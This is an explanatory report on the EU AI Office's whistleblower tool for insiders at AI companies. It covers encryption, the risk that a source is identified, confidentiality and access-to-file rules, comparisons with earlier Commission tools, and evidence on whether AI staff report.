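PPC Land noticed that the footer of the Office's complaint tool has the copyright notice of EQS Group, a German company that sells whistleblowing software. The whistleblower tool has the same kind of secure inbox and very probably runs on the same software. The ECB also uses EQS for reports about banks.

Encryption in transit scrambles a report on its way from the whistleblower's browser to the server, so that the operator of a café's wifi, for example, cannot read it. Encryption at rest scrambles the stored copy, so that someone who steals the disk cannot read it either. The European Commission promises both for its Digital Services Act whistleblower tool in *Securing the Digital Space*. But anyone who has the decryption key can read the report, so its confidentiality also depends on who holds the key.

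According to EQS Group, its software encrypts each report with a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which can only lock a report, but opening the report requires the private key. The company says that its customers manage the keys and that no third party has access. The ECB likewise says that the outside supplier of its own platform cannot read the personal data in reports. If the AI Office has the same arrangement, only people at the Commission can open a whistleblower's report.

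The keys also make the choice of data centre less important. EQS customers can choose to have the platform hosted on Amazon's cloud in the EU or on private clouds in Germany, France or Switzerland, according to a verification report under the EU Cloud CoC, a data protection code for cloud companies. It is unclear which the Commission chose. If it chose Amazon, an American authority might be able to demand the stored data from the company, but would receive only scrambled text.

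Two weak points remain. EQS maintains the software, so in principle a dishonest employee or a hacker could change it to copy reports before it encrypts them. Outside audits make this less likely but cannot rule it out. EQS also sells AI features that transcribe, anonymise and summarise reports, and these need access to the unencrypted content. It is unclear whether the Commission uses them. A whistleblower with evidence against an AI company might well want to know whose model processes the report, and could ask through the inbox before sending details.

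Pingen reports that the encryption is "certified", and the AI Whistleblower Initiative calls the platform ISO-certified. EQS lists an ISO 27001 certificate for its data centres. That standard covers how an organisation manages information security, so the certificate is a good sign, but it does not show that nobody can break into a particular system.

### What encryption cannot hide

An employer is more likely to identify a whistleblower from its own records than by breaking the encryption. Many companies log who opens, copies or prints a document. A company laptop may record the screen, and the company's network can show that someone visited the reporting site, but not what they wrote there. Whistleblowers are therefore safer using their own device on a connection unrelated to work. EQS Group states that its system does not track users, but that does not prevent the employer from tracking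 them.

Files submitted with a report can reveal who sent them. A text document can contain the author's name, old comments and the editing history, and an exported log may include the account that exported it. Some companies give each recipient a slightly different copy of a sensitive document to trace leaks. A screenshot removes most of the hidden data, but it may still show a username or wording unique to the reporter's copy.

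The facts in a report are the hardest part to disguise. Suppose the engineer whose lab did not repeat its cyberattack tests after the further training is one of 3,000 employees, and the lab's managers want to know who talked.

| What the managers learn about the source | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Works at the lab | 3,000 |
| Knew the results of the first tests | 40 |
| Also knew that nobody repeated them after the further training | 12 |
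| Also heard a manager's remark, made in one meeting, that the report quotes | 5 |
| Also downloaded the test log attached to the report | 2 |

The report does not contain her name, and the encryption has worked perfectly, but the managers have only two people left to question.

The lab's managers can narrow the possible sources to twelve people without seeing the report. If the AI Office asks the lab for proof that it repeated the cyberattack tests after the further training, the managers can guess what the source knew. The Office could instead ask for every safety test of every version of the model. A broad request looks like routine supervision, so the lab could not be sure that there was a source. However, the Office's small staff would have many more documents to read.

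The engineer can keep the number at twelve by leaving out the remark and giving the log's title, date and location instead of attaching it. The Office could then demand the log from the lab, which would also help if the case leads to a fine, because the Office would be relying on a copy obtained from the lab. But the lab might delete the log first, so someone who fears this may prefer to take the risk and attach it.

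The language of a report can narrow the group too. If the engineer is the only one of the twelve people who speaks Estonian, it would be safer to write in English. The EDPS similarly warns that an institution may reveal who a whistleblower is if its statistics record the type of case together with the whistleblower's nationality.

### Who sees a report inside the Commission

Three dedicated staff members receive all reports, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, and the Office has promised to ask for consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The European Commission says the Office has documented internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities.

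Three people can keep the engineer's identity secret more easily than 140 could, but they can't investigate everything themselves. Someone who understands cybersecurity tests will have to assess her report, and lawyers will have to decide whether it shows a breach. It is unclear whether colleagues elsewhere in the Commission count as "third parties". If they don't, the three could pass them the full report without asking her.

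The ECB has published more precise rules than the AI Office. Its whistleblowing unit writes a note on the relevant facts for the supervisors who investigate, and leaves out the whistleblower's personal data unless the whistleblower has explicitly consented or a court has ordered disclosure. Whistleblowers can also agree in advance to let the ECB give their details to a national authority, but the authority must explain why it needs them, and the consent covers no other recipient. The AI Office would give whistleblowers more certainty by adopting the same rules, although even a careful note would have to describe the reported problem, such as missing tests, and those details could identify the whistleblower.

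The promise to reveal a whistleblower's identity only with consent probably has exceptions. The EIT (2024), an EU body that funds innovation, allows itself to reveal it without consent if criminal proceedings require it. The AI Office could hardly refuse a binding court order, whatever its policy says.

The longer the Office keeps a report, the longer someone could leak or steal it. EU bodies differ widely in how long they keep personal data from whistleblowing reports. The EIT keeps it for two years. The ECB keeps it for 15 years after closing a case that is relevant to banking supervision, but for only three months if the report is irrelevant. The ECB also deletes the personal data from the supplier's web platform once it has stored the report in its own system. The AI Office's ten-year retention period for complaints by downstream providers need not apply to whistleblowers, who use a different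 channel.

The Office has a reason to keep useful reports for a long time, because it can fine a model provider up to five years after a breach ends. Each investigative step restarts the five years, normally up to a maximum of ten. A whistleblower who changes jobs within the industry may therefore still have a report on file when they apply to the same company again. The EDPS points out that whistleblowers are as vulnerable after a case closes as during it.

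### Whether the promises are binding

The Whistleblower Directive has strict rules on confidentiality, but they are addressed to member states. Under Articles 11 to 13, each country must set up independent and secure channels for external reports, train staff to handle them, and publish how it treats confidential information. Under Article 16, only authorised staff may learn a whistleblower's identity, or any information that could reveal it, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The article makes an exception when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case, including to protect the rights of the accused. Before such a disclosure, the authority must normally warn the whistleblower and explain its reasons in writing.

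The AI Office has adopted these standards voluntarily. If the lab dismissed the engineer, she could rely in a national court on Article 6(4) of the Directive, which covers people who report to EU bodies. But that article would not help her much against the Commission if the Office had revealed her name.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. A lawyer could argue that this extends the Directive's duty of confidentiality to the AI Office, because the AI Act is a regulation and binds the Commission as well as the member states. The Commission could reply that Article 87 widens the subjects the Directive covers but leaves its duties with the member states. The second reading seems more natural, but only the EU's courts could settle the question.

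More general laws do bind the Commission. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU officials to keep professional secrets, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, covers the whistleblower's personal data. None of these laws requires three designated staff or consent before every disclosure. But the EU's courts have held in other fields that an institution cannot depart from its own published rules of conduct without good reason. A whistleblower could argue that this applies to the Office's confidentiality policy.

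### If the Office breaks its word

A complaint about the Office is a complaint against the Commission. The European Ombudsman could only recommend an apology or a change of procedure.

The EDPS has more power. It can investigate how the Commission handled the whistleblower's data and order it to change its practice. It can fine the Commission only if the Commission disobeys an order. The fine is at most €50,000 per infringement, and the money would not go to the whistleblower.

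To get compensation, the whistleblower would have to sue the Commission before the EU's General Court, normally within five years. They would have to show that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, that they suffered real damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Causation could be very hard to prove. If the lab dismissed the engineer, the Commission could argue that the lab had found her through its own download records, and she might be unable to disprove this. An anonymous whistleblower would also have to give their name to the court.

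One whistleblower has won damages from the European Commission for failing to protect his identity. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about the company's anticompetitive contracts for vitamins and asked it to keep his name secret. The Commission did not give the company his name, but it handed over copies of internal documents that allowed the company to identify him. The Swiss police arrested him, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality. It awarded Adams only half of his damages, partly because he had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him.

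The judgment is the best evidence that the duty in the Treaty has legal force, but it came more than ten years after the arrest. It is also a good reason for the engineer to state in her report which details and attachments could identify her, because the Office would then find it harder to claim it had not known.

### What the company under investigation can see

A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it so that it can defend itself properly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees this access to the file, subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality. The more a case depends on a whistleblower's report, the stronger the company's argument for reading it. The rules on access are much more detailed for AI models than for AI systems.

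*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the rules for model providers, does not mention whistleblowers, and its safeguards deal mainly with business secrets. The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July. The Regulation has been in force since 10 August.

The lab gets no access to the file until the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which set out the breaches the Commission thinks it has found. If the Commission closes the case before that stage, the lab never gets access under these rules. Once the Commission sends the findings, the lab itself receives every document they mention, with confidential parts blacked out. If the findings cite the log that the engineer attached, the lab gets a copy and can compare it with its download records.

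Only a limited number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the lab receive the full, unredacted file. They may not show or describe the documents to anyone who has not signed the same terms, including their client. They may use the documents only in that investigation and in related proceedings under the AI Act, so a law firm that has read the engineer's report could not use it to defend the lab in a dispute over her dismissal. The Commission can also require them to read the documents on its premises. Any of them who takes a job with the lab or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

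This is much better for the engineer than sending the file to her managers. But outside advisers who know the lab well may recognise her from the report, and they would then have to discuss the lab's defence with those managers without revealing her identity. The Commission would find a leak hard to trace, since the managers could claim to have worked out her name themselves.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or black out a document even from the outside advisers. It must find that disclosure would probably harm whoever submitted the document, and that this harm outweighs the document's importance to the defence. Losing a career seems a clear harm, and the lab rarely needs to know who sent a log in order to dispute its contents. The lab would have a stronger claim to see the report if it contained something in the lab's favour, such as the engineer's remark that her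 managers honestly believed the further training was harmless.

Article 8(5) of the Regulation also excludes "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents of the Commission" and other authorities from access. The phrase probably covers only the authorities' own confidential information, because covering everybody's would contradict the rule that outside advisers see documents without redactions. Article 8(5) would protect the engineer's identity if the Commission treated it as its own confidential information, or if her report stayed with the three designated staff and only an internal note reached the investigators. The lab could challenge either approach in court.

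The exclusion also lets the Commission disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement". A whistleblower's name will seldom be needed to prove anything about a missing test, but the content of the report might be if the Commission has no other evidence. That is another reason for the Office to get the same facts from the lab's own records before it issues its findings.

The Regulation's consent rule fits poorly with the promise made to whistleblowers. Under Article 9(2), people who voluntarily supply documents for the proceedings "agree" that the Commission may give access to those documents under the Regulation. A whistleblower supplies everything voluntarily, so the Commission could treat her report as consent. The engineer could argue that Article 9(2) covers only what the Commission obtained for proceedings it had already opened, and that she reported before it had opened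 any. But this argument might not cover the answers she later gives through the inbox, and it would also deprive her original report of Article 9's protection for confidential information.

She may also have little time to respond. When the Commission decides that it can disclose something a person has claimed as confidential, that person has one week to object. If they do, the Commission can still order the disclosure, but must wait at least another week. Someone who logs in to the inbox every ten days could miss the first deadline. The engineer should therefore check more often once the Office has opened proceedings, and state in her original report that she objects to any disclosure that could identify her.

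For AI systems that the Office supervises, the main rule is Article 75d(2) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added. It gives companies access to the file through "negotiated disclosure", in which they and the Office agree on who may see what, and the Office decides if they cannot agree. The paragraph expressly protects only one private interest, business secrets, which do not include a whistleblower's name. It also excludes confidential information from access, in almost the same terms as the rules for models and with the same proviso. That exclusion could more easily cover a whistleblower's identity here than under the rules for models, because Article 75d(2) does not entitle outside advisers to an unredacted file.

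More detailed rules for systems are coming and may exclude that reading. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported in October that under the Commission's draft, companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. In November, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, broadly supported the draft's safeguards for access to the file in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. The Institute did not limit this request to whistleblowers, but they would be among those who benefit most.

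The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly by early December 2026. It could meet the request by adding a rule that requires it to black out anything that identifies a whistleblower, even in the copies for outside advisers, unless a court orders otherwise. That rule would protect someone who reports a lab's chatbot, but the engineer's report concerns a model, so the Commission would also have to amend the July regulation to give her the same protection.

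## What did the Commission's earlier whistleblower tools show?

The European Commission had several whistleblower tools before it opened the one for the AI Act, including tools for reporting fraud against the EU's finances and breaches of EU sanctions. Three others are closer precedents because the Commission can itself fine companies under the laws they cover. The oldest dates from 2017 and covers competition law. The other two opened on 30 April 2024, one for the Digital Services Act (DSA) and one for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which is meant to stop the largest digital companies from treating competitors and customers unfairly. People have used these tools, but the Commission has published too little about the results for outsiders to tell how often a report led to anything.

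| Tool | What it covers | Who may use it | Deadlines for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (2017) | Cartels and other breaches of competition law, and since 2023 mergers and State aid | Individuals, and companies that did not take part in the breach | None promised |
| DSA (2024) | Very large online platforms and search engines | Individuals with inside information | None promised |
| DMA (2024) | Seven designated companies | Individuals with inside information | None promised |
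| AI Act (2025) | General-purpose AI models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | People professionally connected to a provider | Seven and fourteen working days, then three to six months |

### The competition tool

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, for instance to fix prices. The Commission used to uncover about two-thirds of the cartels it found through leniency, which lets a company avoid or reduce its fine by confessing and giving evidence against the others. Stephan (2017) described the Commission's new anonymous whistleblower tool as an attempt to correct this over-reliance on leniency. Before then, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Launches Competition Law Anonymous Whistleblower Tool* (2017), the Commission could not pursue tips from people who refused to give their names.

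An outside company runs the messaging system. Whistleblowers type a message into its encryption tool, receive a passcode and log in later to read the Commission's reply. The company passes on the message but not the sender's IP address, according to the European Commission's *Whistleblowers and Informants* page. People willing to give their names can instead email or phone a dedicated team and ask it to keep their identity from others. The Commission encourages people to give their names because a named report is more credible and more likely to lead to action.

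In January 2023 the European Commission (2023) reported that the tool received around 100 messages a year, or almost 600 since its launch. The Commission said the tool had helped it detect breaches faster and had contributed to successful investigations, but it named no investigation and did not say how many messages were usable. Hinck and van den Boom (2025), in *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement*, note that the tool's success rate is not public. They expect it to be much lower than that of leniency because the tool offers no reward.

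Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a legal guide, provides some indirect evidence. It reports that by 2024 the Commission's early cartel investigations came about equally from leniency and from its own initiative. Own-initiative cases therefore seem to have become more common since 2017. But they can also start with a customer's complaint, a tip from a national authority or the Commission's own market research, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to the tool.

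The Commission's decisions don't always settle the question either. In 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included an agreement not to poach each other's staff. The Commission's summary of the decision attributes the case to "market information received from several sources". An employee could easily have known about such an agreement, but the phrase could equally refer to a competitor or another authority. The Commission has a good reason to be vague, since a company that learns there was a whistleblower may try to identify them. That reason doesn't apply to overall figures, such as the share of messages that led to an inspection.

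Germany's cartel office has disclosed more about its own anonymous system. According to Jones Day, the office had received over 1,400 tips since 2012 and traced a €75 million fine in 2015 to one of them. It received nearly three times as many tips a year as the Commission reported, from a single country. The fine is the clearest evidence from any of these tools that an anonymous tip can start a major case.

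A tip may be less valuable to the AI Office than to cartel investigators. Chambers explains that once the Commission opens a cartel case on its own initiative, the companies may compete to hand over evidence in return for lower fines. A tip that only justifies an inspection can therefore lead to much better evidence from the companies. An AI lab that skips a safety test usually has no accomplices, so the Office can't count on getting evidence this way.

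### The two tools of 2024

The DSA and DMA tools resemble the AI Act tool more closely. People can use them to send the Commission inside information about a short list of very large companies, in any official EU language. According to the Commission, the DSA tool covers problems in areas such as content moderation, recommender systems, advertising and the protection of children. The Commission will not use such reports to settle a dispute over one deleted post.

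The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. At the end of 2025 these were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The breaches listed on the European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page include favouring the gatekeeper's own services over those of its business users and combining people's personal data without consent.

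It is not entirely clear who may use the DMA tool. The European Commission's *Citizens and Whistleblower Portal* reserves it for people with inside information, such as current and former employees, and sends businesses to a separate portal for developers. But Hinck and van den Boom treat the tool as open to app developers and other business customers, whom they consider the most useful informants. They note that the form asks about the sender's relationship with the gatekeeper, so a developer could at least explain the connection there.

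Users of the DMA tool get a secure inbox for questions and feedback, but Hinck and van den Boom found no firm deadlines and no obligation on the Commission to respond. In a shorter article about the same research, they write that the tool "functions like a black hole".

The DMA tool received 20 submissions in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). It was open for eight months of that year, so it received two or three a month. The competition tool gets about eight a month, but it covers companies throughout the economy, while the DMA tool covers only seven companies, so 20 submissions is not obviously a low number. The Commission did not say how many were usable, and its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), which covers 2025, does not mention the tool.

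The Commission's page on the DSA tool does not give the number of reports received. A figure may appear in an interview, an answer to a European Parliament question, or a document released on request. Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for such documents.

The Commission's first two DMA fines cannot have started with a report through the tool, because it opened both investigations in March 2024, a month before the tool existed. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or let the company combine their personal data. A whistleblower could have supplied evidence later, but the Commission hardly needed one to discover these practices, since developers could read Apple's terms and Meta showed its users the choice on screen.

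A skipped safety test leaves no such public trace, so the DMA tool's record is a poor guide to how much a single report could matter to the AI Office.

### Did the AI Office go further than its predecessors?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative says the AI Act tool sets a higher standard than the DSA and DMA tools because the AI Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality rules of the Whistleblower Directive. The Commission's pages on the older tools support this. On both pages, the Commission promises encryption and compliance with the data protection law that already binds the EU institutions, but it doesn't promise that only designated staff will read a report or that it will ask for consent before sharing a whistleblower's identity. Hinck and van den Boom also found that the Commission had issued no clear guidelines on how it protects the identity of people who report under the DMA.

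The deadlines may be an even bigger improvement. Hinck and van den Boom argue that whistleblowers need to know when the Commission will contact them, how it will protect their identity, whether they will learn the outcome and how much evidence it needs before it acts. The AI Office has deadlines for its replies, a confidentiality policy and a commitment to give feedback, but it does not appear to have explained how much evidence it needs.

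Informants in cartel cases get fewer promises on the competition tool's website than the AI Office makes on its own, but they have more law to rely on in court. The competition tool's page cites the Directive only as protection against retaliation, so the Initiative is right that the AI Office made a new promise. However, that promise is voluntary, and the rules on access to the file for AI models do not mention whistleblowers. Competition law has binding rules. According to Hinck and van den Boom, complainants can keep their identity from the accused company throughout a case, and the Commission may black out evidence that would reveal it. The EU's courts have recognised this protection in a series of judgments that began with *Adams*.

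The DMA's procedural rules let third parties who submit comments in a case ask the Commission to remove identifying details before the gatekeeper sees the comments. It is less certain that this right covers reports made through the whistleblower tool, because they may arrive before there is a case to comment on.

The DMA tool also had an advantage at launch because the Directive already covered reports of DMA breaches. Users of the AI Act tool had to wait eight months for that coverage. The advantage may have been small in practice, since protection against retaliation depends heavily on national law. Hinck and van den Boom report that only three member states met the 2021 deadline for putting the Directive into national law, and that the Commission had opened infringement proceedings against 24 member states by July 2024.

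### Evidence that concerns two laws

The engineer in the earlier example works at a large video platform whose recommender steers people in financial distress towards ruinous loans. An internal study of the recommender could be evidence under both the AI Act and the DSA. The Commission enforces both laws against the platform, through two teams in the same department. But according to recital 32 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees", so the platform can block that use.

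The veto probably does not cover a report that the AI Office did not ask for. Recitals only help to interpret a law, and the binding rule, Article 75a(8) of the AI Act, limits the use of information "collected pursuant to this Article". Article 75a sets out the Office's powers over AI systems, such as demanding documents and inspecting premises. It does not mention whistleblowers' reports, and the Office does not need any of those powers to receive one.

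The purpose of the rule supports the same conclusion. A company that has to hand over documents for one investigation has a fair interest in knowing what else the Commission will use them for, but a much weaker claim to control documents that somebody else supplied. Asking the platform for permission to use the engineer's study would also reveal that the Commission had it, which might be enough for the managers to work out who sent it.

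The platform's lawyers could reply that the recital refers to information "obtained" under the AI Act, a broader term than "collected", and that the Office obtained the study through a tool it created to enforce that Act. If a court agreed, the DSA team would need the platform's consent to use the engineer's copy as evidence.

The DSA team might still be able to act on what it had learned. In *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use documents from one investigation for a different purpose, but may open a new investigation to check information it found by chance. By analogy, the DSA team could use its own powers to demand the study from the platform. This would work only if the AI Office told the team about the study and the platform had not deleted it.

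Whether or not the restriction covers the report itself, it clearly covers the evidence the AI Office collects afterwards. If the Office reads the engineer's report and demands ten more studies from the platform, it collects them under Article 75a. The DSA team would have to get the platform's agreement to use those studies or request them again. An engineer who reports only under the AI Act could therefore help the Office gather strong evidence that the DSA team cannot freely use.

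So the engineer should file twice, once through each tool. Each team would then have the study under its own law and could start its own requests. The Commission seems to expect this. Its DSA page directs anyone with evidence about the DMA to the DMA tool, and its DMA page does the reverse. The Commission doesn't offer on either page to forward a report. Someone at a company such as Alphabet, which is also a gatekeeper, might have reason to use all three tools.

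The drawback is that more people will read the engineer's evidence, some of them through a channel with no promise to ask for consent before sharing an identity. It would be safest to stay anonymous in both reports and tailor each one to its law. The AI Office needs evidence of how the recommender affects people in financial distress, while the DSA team needs to know what the platform left out of its risk assessment. If the engineer mentions the other report in each one, the two teams can coordinate from the start, but they will also know that both came from the same person. Details that look harmless in either report could then identify the engineer when the two are read together.

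## Do people inside AI companies use the tool?

Nobody outside the European Commission can say whether people inside AI companies use the tool. A year after the tool opened, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the AI Office has received, what they were about or what the Office did with them. The Commission gives no figures on its page about the tool. In November 2026 the Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work. Two days later the AI Board, where the member states sit, discussed market surveillance. Uuk, who summarised both meetings, mentions no whistleblower reports.

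The Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have started with an insider either. They followed the companies' own disclosures. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. An insider may have helped the Office choose them, but there is no public sign that one did.

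No one who resigned from an AI company or spoke out in 2026 appears to have said that they used the tool. This is weak evidence that no one did, because anonymous whistleblowers and the Commission both have strong reasons to keep quiet.

### What a report count could show

If the Commission announced that the tool had received twelve reports, the low number could mean that the labs mostly follow the law or that their staff resolve problems internally. It could also mean that few employees have heard of the tool, or that those who have are afraid to use it.

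Twelve reports might not be a low number. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in August 2025, Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to spot the most serious problems at AI companies. If there are 3,000 of them, twelve reports would mean one for every 250 people. Koch thought there might be only dozens of the gravest cases over the coming years.

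The tool could also succeed even if it receives very few reports. Koch argues that companies improve their internal channels when employees can easily go to a regulator, because the companies would rather hear about a problem before the regulator does. A high count could also be misleading, since five hundred reports might mostly be complaints about chatbots from people who picked the wrong form.

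Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), publishes more useful figures. Its *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* breaks reports down by how they arrived, what they were about and what level of action the FCA took. The AI Office could not safely publish all of this, because only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, while the FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms. If the Office announced that it had received one report about missing cyberattack tests and had acted on it, the lab concerned would probably recognise itself.

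The AI Office could still publish yearly totals in a few broad categories, such as how many reports fell within its remit and how many led to a request for information. These totals would reveal very little about any one whistleblower and would show whether people understand which breaches to report to the Office.

### What AI company staff think of reporting

Surveys can help explain why people might not report, though the evidence is thin. In 2025 AIWI surveyed employees of leading AI companies. It passed separate links for each company around its network and also put out a public call. It collected no names or contact details. Koch gave these results on the podcast while the survey was still running:

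| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had little or no confidence that a government would understand their concern or act on it | 100% |
| Wanted AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies | 100% |
| Knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% |
| Worked at a company that says it has a whistleblowing policy, but did not know of it or where to find it | 55% |
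| Had low confidence in their own ability to judge risks | About half |

Koch added that the vast majority had received no training on their company's reporting system. He did not say how many people answered. Eleven respondents would be enough to produce every percentage in the table, but there may have been many more.

People who fill in a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried about their employers, which would exaggerate the distrust. But they should also be more likely than their colleagues to know about support groups and company policies, so awareness among ordinary employees may be even lower than in the table.

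The survey was done before the tool existed, and Koch described the question as one about governments in general, so it can't show that staff distrust the AI Office. His example was a researcher in California trying to explain a puzzling finding about a model's internals to a state attorney general. He was already pressing for a specialist channel at the AI Office, and he said respondents strongly supported having one dedicated place to report.

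AIWI campaigns for such channels and advised the Office on this one, so it had a reason to choose supportive comments when it published quotations from the survey. It also seems to have reworded some of them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an employee who expects the use of official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Koch used almost the same words on the podcast and said they had been rephrased. Rewording protects people whose style might identify them, but readers then cannot tell how strongly the employees expressed their views.

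Some support comes from outside the whistleblowing groups. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, which describes part of a doctoral project, reports that workplace culture keeps engineers from acting on risks they recognise. The researchers plan to test this in a larger survey.

AIWI has started another survey, with Coventry University, of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes questions that outsiders would struggle to answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one. None of the six companies is based in the EU, so the results will leave out the staff of Mistral, the French developer, many of whom could rely on EU protection if they used the tool.

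### People who aren't sure there is a problem

The doubts about judging risks may matter more than they seem, because a person who can't tell whether something is wrong has little reason to look for a regulator. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who donates to AIWI and helps it raise money, described being in this position. In late 2022 he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and found that he could easily get around the safety measures in one version. OpenAI would not tell him what it planned to do about this. He asked friends who worked on AI safety for their opinion, then went to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI removed him from the testing programme for having talked to outsiders.

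Labenz said he would not have gone to a regulator, because he did not know whom to approach or how they would understand the problem. When OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards, he concluded that the company had better safeguards than it had shown him.

An outside tester with the same worry could now probably take it to the AI Office, which can demand the answers that OpenAI refused to give Labenz. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) counts this kind of expert assessment among the tool's main benefits. AIWI also runs its own service, where people who aren't ready to go to an authority can ask independent experts a question anonymously, without naming their employer or sharing confidential information.

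### Where concerns go instead

Most whistleblowers try their own company first. According to a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cited by AIWI, three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first raised the matter internally. AIWI also collected cases from AI and technology companies, and in most of them the person reported outside the company only after an internal attempt had failed. The AI Office may therefore never hear of a problem if the company fixes it or if the employee gives up after a bad experience.

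The companies' internal channels are hard to judge from outside. When AIWI compared six developers, only OpenAI had published its policy, and none had published figures on what happened to reports. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. Employees who hear that may well decide to report outside the company instead.

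Some insiders go to the press. AIWI's collection has six people who gave their names and sixteen anonymous cases, and AIWI says that anonymous reporting through journalists far outpaced public disclosure over a year. AIWI could find these cases because somebody had published them, but it would have no way of finding an employee who quietly used the tool. Its collection therefore can't show whether insiders prefer journalists to the AI Office.

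### Staff outside the EU

Many of the people with the most to report work in or near San Francisco. EU protection against retaliation depends on a worker's contract rather than nationality, so a German with a Californian contract normally doesn't have it, while an American colleague employed under Irish law at the lab's Dublin office can.

American law fills only part of the gap. California's Labor Code protects employees who report breaches of state, federal or local law to a government agency, as LawAI, a legal research group, explains, but it does not list EU law. Suppose the engineer whose lab did not repeat its cyberattack tests worked in San Francisco. If the lab's failure breached only the AI Act, the code probably would not protect her for reporting it to the AI Office. If it also breached an American law, she would have a better case, but she might still have to argue that the AI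 Office counts as a government agency.

In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged the US Congress to broaden its proposals for a law to protect AI whistleblowers. The paper describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The AI Act has since made it illegal in the EU to release the most capable models without evaluating them, which helps employees in the EU much more than those in California.

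The problem also affects staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law can protect people who report breaches of foreign law, but it sets stricter conditions when the recipient of the report is not on an official list. The AI Office does not appear to be on that list.

AIWI says some Americans may be able to get protection through the SEC if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. Koch's example on the podcast was a company that tells investors it is the safest because of its safety policy and then doesn't follow the policy. If the engineer's lab had told investors that it tested every version of its models, she might have such a case.

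But she would have to report to the SEC as well. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the protection in the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, covers only people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI says that she would not automatically lose SEC protection by reporting to the AI Office.

### Would an American have a reason to use it?

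AIWI argues that Americans might approach the AI Office for the same reasons Europeans approach the SEC, namely confidentiality, expertise and trust that the regulator will act. It points out that the SEC gave 20% of its whistleblower awards in 2021 to people outside the United States. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Koch also noted that American regulators accept tips from abroad, although they have limited power to protect the informants.

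The obvious objection is that the SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million, while the AI Office pays nothing. AIWI acknowledges this difference, but it undermines the 20% figure more than AIWI admits. The 20% is a share of awards, so it counts only people who received money and can't show how many foreigners would have gone to the SEC for confidentiality and expertise alone.

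Some people report without a reward. The Commission's competition tool, which offers none, receives about a hundred messages a year. But employees of AI labs can have far more to lose than most. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers*, an article by a doctoral researcher, calls for financial incentives to offset the career risk. A reward would help most if it were large and fairly certain. It would help less if the person needed an income during the years before a case ends.

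Of AIWI's three reasons, expertise seems the most convincing. Agence Europe reports that the AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. A researcher would probably find it easier to explain a missing evaluation to them than to a state attorney general. Trust in enforcement is harder to justify, because the Office has had its powers over model providers for only four months. Confidentiality is valuable, but an American has much less protection if it fails. The engineer in San Francisco would therefore have a stronger reason than a colleague in Dublin to stay anonymous and leave the test log out of her report.

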